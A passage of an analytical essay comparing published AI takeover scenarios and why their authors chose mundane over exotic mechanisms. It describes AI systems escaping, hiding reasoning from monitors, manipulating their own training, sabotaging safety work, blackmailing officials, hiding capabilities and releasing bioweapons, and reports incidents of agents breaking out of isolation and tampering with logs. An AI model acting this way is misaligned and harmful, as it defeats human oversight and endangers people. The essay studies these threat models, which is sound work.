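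From there the headquarters grows like a business, buying more computers, building factories and paying manufacturers to make robots with hidden back doors. The authorities may well notice something, but by then the headquarters may have enough weapons and allies to make them hesitate, as many small countries do today, and the scale of the threat may still be unclear. When the headquarters is ready to attack, AIs elsewhere join in. People can switch those AIs off, but they would lose their own workforce in the middle of a war.

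Karnofsky, drawing on the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that running very few AIs might not be safer. Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If ordinary computers can run human-level AI but hardly any of them do, a single escaped system has plenty of room to multiply. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies, earn some money, and rent more servers through human allies. To outsiders, the operation might look like a small finance firm with a large computing bill.

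### Weapons, secrecy and coordination

Every step so far is mundane, but Karnofsky's list of ways to win the final conflict includes advanced weapons research, and he specifically mentions bioweapons. A reader who rejected another story because of its engineered pathogen will find one here too, though only as one option among several. The AIs could also build overwhelming numbers of ordinary weapons or hack most of the weapons that people own. Those options don't require a pathogen, but they are much harder to hide than a virus, and Karnofsky gives few details about how they would work.

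The AIs may not stay at human level either. Millions of AIs working as researchers would presumably improve AI, and Chan and colleagues estimate how fast that could happen if AIs did all the research. In their model, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. They warn that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration. *Counting AGIs* describes several ways AI could stay near human level for a while, including a government ban or a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

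None of this refutes Karnofsky, who never claims that superintelligence is unlikely, only that the danger doesn't require it. This is another lower-bound argument.

Large numbers also make secrets harder to keep. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the plan by mistake, people would see about 300 exposures a year. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents but doubts that they would make the whole world stop using AI. We can't judge that political prediction from the number of copies.

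Karnofsky's scenario depends most on the AIs cooperating with one another. He mostly takes this for granted, and mentions in a footnote that they could open email accounts. Communicating would be easy, but it is less clear why AIs from rival companies would want the same future, or why one of them wouldn't gain more by reporting the others. Karnofsky also responds to the objection that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. He says that only the total strength of AIs and of humans matters, but that is true only if the AIs are already on the same side.

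Copies of a single model are a more plausible alliance because their training was identical. Some evidence about them comes from a 2026 incident, described by Chan and colleagues, in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that agents from one developer can cooperate on a narrow task against instructions, but not that they shared a long-term goal or that another company's agents would have joined them.

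AIs have also attempted other steps in the scenario, though nobody has yet seen one set up anything like a headquarters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in a hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to get it approved. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

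### Removing the science fiction on purpose

Ricón did not think the number of copies mattered much, because one sufficiently capable system would be dangerous enough. He wrote *Set Sail For Fail?* mainly to answer a complaint, quoted from *For FAI*, that nanotechnology made AI risk sound needlessly like science fiction. He therefore ruled out nanotechnology beyond what living things can already do. He also ruled out an AI that keeps redesigning itself to become far more intelligent, and any persuasive ability greater than the best human con artist's.

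The AI in Ricón's essay still thinks fast, has an excellent memory and plans well. Ricón asks readers to imagine that everyone at Google could think 100 times faster, remember as much as they liked and share thoughts without holding meetings. The essay gives this AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, so that the argument can focus on how the AI could do it.

In one of Ricón's sketches, the AI steals someone's identity and registers a company online. It poses as a brilliant recluse who is spending an inheritance on building robots, and hires a chief of staff who never meets the founder. It also invents colleagues who chat with the real employees online, because a tiny firm that achieved too much would look suspicious. Once the robots are good enough, the factory can run without human workers.

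Ricón acknowledges that someone would eventually notice a factory without workers, and that it is unclear whether anyone can develop good robots without experts on site and a lot of trial and error. Without nanotechnology, the AI needs either those robots or human cooperation, so releasing a deadly disease early would be a mistake. Ricón still includes bioweapons but expects the AI to use them at first mainly in limited tactical attacks. The AI might release a plague later, once it could manage without people.

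The technology in this scenario is mundane, but a mind with the abilities of a very large company, running at 100 times human speed, is well beyond human level. The story will be easier to believe than Yudkowsky's only for readers who accept that such a mind could exist but doubt the nanomachines.

Removing the exotic technology has a practical benefit, because people can start defending what the plot depends on. If an AI must use data centres, banks and factories, better security there lowers its chances of taking over. Ricón argues that researchers have neglected this kind of work. A reviewer of the essay compared the proposal to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller roadside barriers. Ricón accepted that making one system safe is normally cheaper than adapting the whole world to an unsafe one, but replied that some people will build unsafe systems anyway.

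Another writer answered sceptics by keeping a vastly superhuman AI and making everything else as mundane as possible. The precedent was Stuxnet, a malicious program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges while technicians saw false readings. In the writer's plot, an AI company relies on an adviser system that it doesn't understand. The adviser produces a steady stream of discoveries and secretly installs copies of itself at rival laboratories. Competing countries then fill their factories and armies with robots under its control, because any country that refuses will fall behind. The AI also controls what the experts monitoring all this see on their screens.

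By the end of the story, the AI has many ways to kill people, and the writer doesn't think it matters much which one it uses. The hard part was automating the economy, which the writer thinks could take twenty years, and people did most of that themselves. But if people will automate the economy for their own reasons, a story about losing control may not need an AI that plots against them.

### Getting what we can measure

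*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), begins with such a story. Christiano thought a sudden coup by a malicious machine was probably the wrong picture. The essay starts from the fact that trial and error works only on goals someone can measure. A city can count reported crimes, for example, but not unreported ones.

Suppose the city asks an AI system to reduce crime and judges it by the number of crimes reported. The system will find whatever methods lower that number. Some will prevent crimes, but others will discourage victims from reporting them or hide police failures. For a while people notice and choose a better measure. But each correction makes the arrangement more complicated, until people need AI to tell them whether the measure is still accurate. They then have to judge that AI by something they can measure, so the same problem returns.

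Christiano expects the same thing to happen in business and politics. Companies pursue profit by manipulating their customers and regulators. Investors grow rich on paper while advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world. People who want to stop have little evidence to cite, because incomes really are rising and the abuses resemble ordinary lobbying. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

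The second half of the essay returns to AI that seeks power. Training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. An AI that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because scoring well gets it used and trusted. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, they also favour those best at seeming honest. Christiano doesn't claim to know how common such systems would be.

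In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems have an incentive to be useful as long as people could recover from a rebellion. That changes once society depends on them so heavily that it could not survive if they failed together. During a war or a cyberattack, a few automated systems might break down and disrupt others. The influence-seekers would then gain more by competing for control of what is left than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a bang", but he also describes a quieter one, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out.

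Many readers remember only the first half, the "whimper". A Vox writer took it to be about human irrelevance, and a commenter complained that Christiano's wording led people to think no robot army would ever seize control. Christiano agreed that the ending had been unclear. He expected a robot takeover soon after the events in the first half, perhaps within about a year, largely because AI would by then be improving extremely fast.

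He concentrated on the earlier period for two main reasons. By the time robots are killing people, it is too late to do anything. He also thought that readers who picture killer robots underestimate the problem, because they assume the task is to build machines that don't kill, which he considers the easier part. These are good reasons, but his choice means that the best-known story of gradual decline describes only the first part of what its author expected.

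### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control even if no AI seeks power and every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well mainly because none of them can function without people. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control, but the need for human labour is much of what keeps these systems serving people, and nobody has seen what happens without that need.

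In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working and decide what the economy produces by spending it. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, ordinary buyers have less influence over what gets produced. The expectation of automation speeds this up, because fewer people train for a job that AI may soon do. Skilled workers then become scarce, which gives employers another reason to buy AI.

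Falling wages may be a late warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers would have little reason to object while their wages were rising.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. This dependence is weaker in countries that live on oil revenue, and their rulers can often be less responsive to citizens. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

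Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers to spread them, so a movement that destroyed its own members tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other would let such ideologies spread without living followers. They could also produce and test new ideas much faster than societies learn to resist the bad ones.

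Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another would shift the problem from the first to the second. If voters made the government tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, for example, people would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to win further freedom from regulation, which would bring in more profits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that making each AI obey its owner would be enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

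They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose their say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows fiftyfold while human incomes only double. People who used to receive all the income now receive 4% of it, but they are twice as rich and may not complain. Manufactured goods may become very cheap. But land is limited, and if its price rises in line with the whole economy, a family's income will buy one twenty-fifth as much of it as before.

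### Would people let it happen?

Most of the feedback in this account works in the same direction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that real societies also push back. Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario treat technology as a force that develops by itself while people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could produce mass movements and open conflict long before any takeover, and countries might go in different directions.

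The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, but they mostly answer that those who hold back from using AI will lose to those who don't. This argument is more convincing for some activities than for others. A country that kept human fighter pilots might lose a war, but it is hard to see what would force it to give up human judges. Christiano allows for popular movements and cautious governments, but he gives them only a few sentences and assumes they fail.

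However, conflict would not necessarily save anyone. Governments would be most tempted to automate their armies during a war, and Christiano's influence-seeking systems would also have their best opportunity then. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a rough decline could have the same outcome.

It is also hard to decide when control has been lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AIs spend without supervision, but they can't say at what values the process becomes irreversible. Still, these measures make the theory easier to test than most takeover stories. If AI became able to do nearly all jobs and people's share of income and influence held steady for decades, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

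It is also unclear whether anyone has to die. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible, because people need land, energy and food that AI-run businesses might put to more profitable uses. But an economy fifty times larger could feed everyone for a tiny fraction of its output, and a few wealthy owners or one surviving welfare programme could pay for it. The reply is that people would then depend on charity and couldn't insist that it continue. This is a strong argument that they would be powerless, but it gives much less reason to think they would all die. A writer who wants a gradual story to end in extinction has to add a cause of death, usually an army of robots or an engineered pathogen.

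## What recent authors left out, and how readers responded

The best-known takeover stories of 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and AI 2027, both use an engineered disease and a large force of robots. Their authors expect a real superintelligence to have stranger and more powerful means. They have explained publicly what they left out, so readers can compare the stories with what the authors believe.

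### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable and runs it on all its computers at once for 16 hours to test it on hard mathematics problems. During the run, Sable develops a way of thinking that Galvanic's alarms don't detect. It wants to escape, but Galvanic plans to release only a smaller version. Sable therefore shapes its reasoning so that the company's next round of training will pass its goals on.

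After the release, the copies that people watch least closely find one another. Some steal the full Sable from Galvanic, and others steal cryptocurrency to rent computers for it. Sable recruits people, including some who think it is their boyfriend, and builds robot factories and biological laboratories. It still needs people to maintain the data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone yet. It releases a virus that feels like a slight cold and, a month later, gives each patient an average of twelve different cancers. People desperate for cures lend Sable enormous computing power, and use AI throughout the economy to make up for the lost work. The virus keeps mutating, so they have to continue. Eventually Sable works out how to make itself much smarter without changing what it wants. Once it has enough robots to keep the power on, or has invented nanotechnology, it no longer needs people.

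In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they chose a takeover plot in which the AI has no general ability to build things with atomic precision. Their stated reason is that a superintelligence could win without an overwhelming technological advantage, so the book doesn't need to assume one, though they think it would probably have one. They don't doubt the physics of atomically precise construction, which they defend at length on the same page. They think the AI would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses".

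By the authors' own account, the AI in the story wins with fewer advantages than they expect a real AI to have. This suits a lower-bound argument, because a reader who rejects nanotechnology can still accept the takeover. The book warns that the story is only an example, but a reader could take this to mean only that the details might differ. The supplement makes the stronger claim that the real contest would probably be far more one-sided.

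The supplement also includes a version of Yudkowsky's older plot, in which airborne replicators kill almost everyone at the same moment, this time with a toxin. The only exceptions Yudkowsky and Soares mention are people who have spent the past month on a submarine.

The book's story ends in a very different style from the takeover. In Chapter 9, the AI's technology is at the limits of what physics allows. The AI takes hydrogen from stars for fuel, boils the oceans to cool its machinery, and builds minds the size of stars. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. They admit that each technology they name is speculative, but find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits than which machines it would use.

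The chapter's speculative technologies include artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines, which the supplement classes as molecular nanotechnology. Nanotechnology returns after humanity has lost, when the outcome no longer depends on it. If someone proved it impossible, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rewrite the ending, but Sable could still win with its robots. The two wrote the chapter partly to show that the consequences would reach far beyond Earth. The risk is that readers who found the cryptocurrency theft believable will finish the story thinking about star-sized minds.

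### A simpler Sable for video

AI in Context, the video channel of 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. The channel published a list of its changes, with eight examples and the reasons for them. It gave simplicity as a reason for seven and similarity to current AI systems as a reason for six.

In the book, Sable has several abilities that AI in Context thought current models lacked but might gain within a few years. One is a "parallel scaling law": Sable thinks better the more machines it runs on, as if 200,000 brains shared their memories. Its 200,000 chips each take a hundred steps of thought a second, which adds up to more than a trillion steps in 16 hours. At one English word per step, a person would need about 14,000 years to think a trillion steps. Sable also reasons in *neuralese*, long lists of numbers that people can't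 read the way they read words.

AI in Context's Sable is closer than the book's Sable to a larger version of today's chatbots. It runs as many separate copies and reasons in tokens. It also retrains itself directly, whereas the book's Sable manipulates Galvanic's training. AI in Context says it made these changes to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without any breakthrough in design, and did not mean them as criticism of the book's realism. Karnofsky makes the same kind of argument with human-level AI.

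The eight changes mostly make the AI's mind more familiar, and none of them replaces a weapon. They help viewers who doubt that such a mind could exist, but do little for those who find the virus implausible.

Some of the changes also create new problems for the plot. A viewer can easily understand an AI that retrains itself, but the story then has to explain why the company let it alter its own workings. Readable reasoning is a bigger problem, because the author has to find another way for the AI to hide its thoughts. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write that scenario, treats neuralese as one of the main differences between the scenario's two endings. In one, the AIs adopt neuralese, researchers can't see them plotting, and humanity loses. In the other, companies insist on English and monitor it, and the AIs never manage to coordinate a successful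 plot.

AI in Context also left out a detail about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have tried to prove since the nineteenth century. In the book, Sable solves a few of the problems that Galvanic sets. It could also prove the hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract more attention than it wants. AI in Context gives both of its usual reasons for the cut.

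To accept the detail, readers must believe both that an AI could do such mathematics and that it would hide the ability for strategic reasons. Better AI mathematicians would make the first part seem more ordinary, but would be little evidence for the second. If an author limits a fictional AI to what current systems can do, real ones may soon overtake it. But progress in mathematics doesn't mean that nanotechnology will advance just as quickly, because building a new machine requires physical work that finding and checking a proof does not.

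80,000 Hours also tries to make the story believable by listing sources for seven of its elements, such as an AI that resists being switched off or notices that someone is testing it. Most of the sources describe things that real systems have done or that companies have said. They offer precedents for the AI's behaviour but not for the takeover itself. Still, listing them may be more useful than any of the cuts, because Engagious, the firm that ran focus groups in 2026, found that a real incident persuaded people better than warnings from company leaders.

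### AI 2027 and the ordinary lobbyist

In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, people have more warning. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to do AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 likes succeeding at its tasks and treats honesty as an annoying constraint, as a profit-seeking chief executive might treat regulations. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

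This vote leads to the "race" ending. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes the best adviser officials have ever had, and persuades the army to let it build weapons and robots. An equally misaligned Chinese AI does the same in Beijing. The two then propose a peace treaty under which a single new system, programmed to care about both countries, will replace them. The new system is actually a compromise between the two AIs. In 2030 it releases biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors. In the other ending, the company slows down and people keep control.

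In a box headed "Superpersuasion", the AI Futures Project explains why it left out the claim that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. The writers say such claims make readers sceptical, and they are unsure a superintelligence could do this to a typical person. Agent-5 instead uses ordinary lobbying and office politics. It gives excellent advice, trades favours, and perhaps blackmails an official when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. The writers think the story underestimates superhuman persuasion, since the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

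A forecaster who leaves something out because it may be false is being accurate, while one who leaves it out because readers will scoff is making the forecast less accurate so that it will be taken more seriously. The box lists both reasons together, so a reader can't tell how much each one mattered.

Alexander's account suggests that readers' likely reactions mattered a good deal. The team debated whether to include superpersuasion and ended up "weakly predicting" that it is possible. They worried that people would exaggerate it into an instant, godlike power of hypnosis and then dismiss it. Alexander considered it only a few steps beyond a very good salesman or Steve Jobs.

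Alexander argues for superpersuasion by comparing charisma with running. If the laws of physics limited everyone to 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. Usain Bolt does stand out, so the human record is not close to any physical limit. The most charismatic people also stand out, which suggests that someone could be more persuasive still. The comparison makes it unlikely that persuasion stops exactly at the human record, but it gives no estimate of how much further persuasion could go. A runner's speed doesn't depend on anyone's consent, whereas the person being persuaded can become suspicious or leave the room. Alexander also says that the plot would not change much if superpersuasion were impossible.

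### Car factories and algae

Another box discusses how quickly a robot economy could grow. In the main story, superintelligent managers use existing industry to build robots, which then build better factories. By the end of 2028, production reaches a million robots a month. Without help from the human economy, the robot economy would double in about a year. The AI Futures Project compares this with a car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year.

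The box then describes much faster growth. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The writers suggest that the robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of indigestible algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

At that rate, there would be about 120 doublings in two months. If nothing slowed the growth, a single cell covering ten millionths of a square millimetre would need about 85 doublings to cover every ocean on Earth. An economy that doubles once a year grows by about 12% in the same two months. The story and the box describe very different futures, and a reader who doesn't open the box will see only the slower one.

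The box also refers readers to a few pages on the subject by the research group Forethought, and the box's writers say they "basically agree with" those pages. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages: AIs first direct human workers, then run factories full of robots, and finally use nanotechnology. In AI 2027, people probably lose their last chance to control the AI at the end of 2027, before the first stage begins, and the AI kills them during the second.

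A reader on LessWrong complained that AI 2027 was not science-fictional enough and that its ending was written to be respectable rather than accurate. The reader argued that AIs would have every reason to make self-copying machines as small as possible, because smaller ones copy themselves faster and can live on what they find around them. The reader added that a story without such machines assumes that millions of superintelligences, each thinking tens or hundreds of times faster than a person, would make no progress in biology or nanotechnology for years. The reader suggested that authors who want to avoid nanotechnology could at least describe the smallest self-copying machine that critics would accept.

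This criticism is stronger against AI 2027 than it would be against the story of Sable. The Sable story is a lower-bound argument, so leaving out a powerful technology doesn't weaken it, since the AI wins without it. But AI 2027 was meant as a forecast, and a forecast that leaves out something the forecaster expects is wrong in a predictable direction.

One of AI 2027's co-authors agreed. The co-author had argued at the time for a much crazier ending with nanotechnology and superpersuasion, and still thought it was a mistake not to write one. Another participant pointed out that the faster replicators were in the box. The original critic accepted that the box deserved a mention, but said the main story still ignored the race to build the smallest replicator. A third participant thought respectability was a good enough reason for the omission, because a scenario that doesn't try to convince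 people who consider nanotechnology impossible will have little influence outside a small circle.

People who worked on AI 2027 disagreed about whether its most mundane part, the robot factories, was too tame or too fast. Alexander doubted the speed. The precedent for the factories is Willow Run, a bomber plant that Ford built for the US government during the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber every hour. AI 2027 assumes that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year. Alexander admitted to being sceptical, though he had only "vague heuristics" to set against the forecasters' research.

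AI 2027 becomes much stranger once people have lost. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies. By 2035, material from the planets forms rings of satellites around the sun, and engineered creatures, as different from humans as corgis are from wolves, sit in imitation offices approving of everything they see. Yudkowsky and Soares also put the most exotic material in their book after the takeover.

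The biological weapons in AI 2027 are less mundane than they sound. A dozen infect nearly everyone without causing symptoms, then a chemical spray triggers them, and most people die within hours. No such weapon is known to exist. Readers may accept it more easily than nanomachines because they know what an infection is, even though AI 2027 barely explains how the weapon would work.

### The galaxies in AI 2040

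The AI Futures Project made similar choices in its next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), which it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. They then keep AI at about the level of the greatest human experts while researchers learn how to build smarter AI safely. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

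At the end of the scenario, superintelligences help people plan humanity's future among the stars. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project moved this material from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement. The team feared that Washington policymakers would "get weirded out" by reading about the type of auction that decides who gets how many galaxies. Alexander makes a similar cut in the post's list of what someone might create by misusing advanced medical technology, which begins with bioweapons and mirror life and ends with "things I won't mention because you'll accuse them of being implausible".

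The AI Futures Project kept other details in its scenario that readers were likely to find incredible. The American economy more than doubles in some years, and the government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the scenario would probably have spread better with less growth, but that its authors were describing what they thought would happen.

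The growth may be treated differently from the galaxies because it is part of the case for the plan. Alexander's main argument for slowing AI down is that even a slow version would produce enough wealth to satisfy everyone. Nothing in the proposed treaty depends on the galaxies, so they can go in an epilogue.

Some readers still found the part about galaxies, the strangest in the scenario, after the team moved it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that people who are already rich could buy up other people's galaxies, leaving everyone else in a permanent underclass, though a rich one by present standards. Its author would still be grateful for the future in *AI 2040*, and considers it better than at least 95% of possible futures. On LessWrong, another reader doubted that anyone would have enough money to buy most people's shares. These readers evidently took the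 idea seriously enough to argue about its fairness and economics. But they are not the policymakers the team was worried about, so we can't tell from their responses whether the team was right to move it.

### What readers objected to

Millions of people read AI 2027, including Vice President Vance, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026). It also pleased some people who expect a more exotic takeover. MIRI, the organisation best known for talking about nanotechnology, approved of it even though it leaves nanotechnology out. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises its emphasis on AI that improves itself, calls the race ending the only realistic path in it, and says the slowdown ending needs "wildly optimistic miracles".

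In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of AI 2027's writers compared AI 2027 with the book's Sable story. The reviewer accepted that any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction, but thought it should be more like *The Martian*, where events seem normal once the reader accepts the technology, than like *Star Wars*. The reviewer considered AI 2027 a big advance by this standard and the Sable story needlessly dramatic. The reviewer had a stake in the comparison, but also described the book as impressive and a good introduction for ordinary people.

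Most of the plot twists that the reviewer found excessive were mundane, such as stolen cryptocurrency, a secret copy of Sable on computers in North Korea, and people falling in love with a chatbot. None of these requires new physics, but each gave readers another chance to think the story sounded crazy. AI 2027 has fewer daring escapes because people give its AIs power for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Replacing nanomachines with hacking may therefore not make a story much more believable if the author also has to add several plot twists.

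The reviewer's other main complaint was the pace. Sable becomes dangerous within a single 16-hour run because of the parallel scaling law, which the reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had introduced without justification. Without it, several competing AIs might improve gradually over years and give people time to notice problems. AI in Context dropped the same law from its video.

Much of the informed criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares concerns the AI's motives. 80,000 Hours lists six critiques on its page about the video, three of the book and three of its authors' wider views. Judging by their titles, most are about what an AI would want after training, or whether human evolution is a good guide to that, and none is about nanotechnology or any other weapon. The six include the essay in which Barnett and colleagues call such stories unfalsifiable. The list is only 80,000 Hours' selection,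 but a more believable weapon would make little difference to critics like these.

The most common doubts about AI 2027 and *AI 2040* concern timing and what AI will be able to do, and neither including nor leaving out nanomachines would settle them. One critic of AI 2027 thought almost every important detail was wrong, because many events each had to happen on schedule and any delay made the later ones less likely. Vitalik Buterin mainly objected that nobody's defences improve in the scenario, but he also expected superintelligence to take longer than it allows. Mowshowitz found that the loudest objection to *AI 2040* came from people who don't expect superintelligence soon, or who doubt that AI will transform the economy as the scenario describes.

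Readers also disputed the politics, which is the most mundane part and takes no training in chemistry to question. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* wondered why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, a popular and legally possible step that the scenario doesn't consider. Others doubted that China would sign a treaty that kept it behind the United States. Some of these objections may be wrong.

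Readers still compared the toned-down stories with science fiction, some because they found them too tame. One reader of *AI 2040* found it hard to believe that people could still be in charge after ten years alongside millions of human-level AIs. The story reminded this reader of science fiction in which the author artificially delays the takeover to leave room for human-sized plot twists. The critic who rejected nearly every detail of AI 2027 noticed that it avoided the word "singularity" and suspected that this was an attempt to be taken seriously.

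None of this shows how readers would have responded to AI 2027 if it had included nanomachines, because no such version was published. Its large audience is consistent with the view that restraint helped, but the authors' forecasting record, the unusually detailed timeline and rapid progress in real AI could also have attracted readers. Mowshowitz calls the scenario's record so far remarkably accurate, and Alexander credits it with predicting the rise of AI coding agents in early 2026, but these near-term predictions are a particularly poor guide to whether the ending was right, because the takeover happens in 2030.

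In the May 2027 section of AI 2027, officials still underestimate AI, partly because superintelligence sounds to them like science fiction. The writers evidently expected some real readers to react the same way. They could have their AI use familiar means, such as lobbying and car factories, but the story still depended on superintelligence.

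## How the choice of mechanism skews the public record of threat models

Outsiders rely on the *public record*, the body of published threat models and stories, to learn what researchers fear. If many writers avoid the same kind of mechanism, the record will understate how seriously they take it, even if every story is sincere. Readers can correct for an omission when the author is open about it, as Yudkowsky and Soares and the AI 2027 team were, but correcting for a whole field is harder because most authors don't explain what they left out.

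### A filter between belief and publication

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers think of 1,000 takeover stories, with each kind in proportion to how likely they consider it. They put 50% on exotic routes, 30% on victory by numbers (as in Karnofsky's scenario) and 20% on gradual loss of control. They expect readers to scoff at the exotic stories, so they publish only a fifth of those and four fifths of the rest.

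| Route | Researchers' belief | Chance of publication | Stories published | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exotic | 50% | 0.2 | 100 | 20% |
| Victory by numbers | 30% | 0.8 | 240 | 48% |
| Gradual loss of control | 20% | 0.8 | 160 | 32% |

Victory by numbers now looks like the leading theory, although nobody has changed their mind. In general, if researchers give route *i* a share *bᵢ* of their belief and publish it with probability *fᵢ*, its share of the record is

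*sᵢ* = *bᵢfᵢ* ÷ Σ*bⱼfⱼ*.

A reader who knew the publication rates could undo the filter by dividing each share by its rate: 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60 and 32 ÷ 0.8 = 40. These add up to 200, so the original beliefs were 50%, 30% and 20%. Knowing only that an exotic story is a quarter as likely to appear as any other would also be enough.

Readers don't know that ratio and can't work it out from the stories, because researchers whose beliefs were split 20%, 48% and 32% and who published everything would produce the same record. A reader who suspected a filter, but guessed that exotic stories were half as likely to appear as other stories, would estimate the belief in exotic routes at a third. If writers never publish stories about a route, its share of the record is zero however strongly they believe in it, so no correction can recover the strength of that belief.

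The error could also grow over time. If newcomers took their beliefs from this record and then held back exotic stories at the same rate, only about 6% of what they published would be exotic (0.04 out of 0.68). Asking them privately wouldn't reveal all of the loss, because some of it would be in what they believe. Real newcomers also talk to older colleagues and think for themselves, so the effect would probably be weaker.

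### What researchers told two surveys

To find out whether such a gap exists, someone has to ask researchers what they believe and compare the answers with what is in print. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came fairly close. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability of each of five well-known scenarios:

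- one hostile superintelligence quickly takes over the world
- AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically, as in the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in the first half
- AI leads to or worsens a war between humans
- somebody misuses AI deliberately

A sixth option covered all other scenarios.

The median estimates for the five scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of these scenarios had no public write-up. So there was a gap between what researchers believed and what outsiders could read.

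This doesn't show that anyone was embarrassed. Writing a good scenario takes time, and most of the alternatives to the superintelligence story had become prominent only in the previous four years. "Other" also combines many small possibilities, and a few respondents used it for variations on the five scenarios.

Among the scenarios that had write-ups, the skew was the opposite of the one in the invented example. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett note that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, though respondents considered them all about equally likely. 69% of respondents had also lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. In 2020, then, the scenario with the most exotic AI probably took up too much of the public record. Some of the later restraint may have been a reaction to this.

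The respondents also disagreed so much that it is misleading to speak of what "researchers" believe. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Even a public record that matched the average would misrepresent most of the individuals. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The questions were also flawed, and some respondents weren't sure whether to count a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a shortened version of the results, which left out part of the best evidence about unpublished beliefs.

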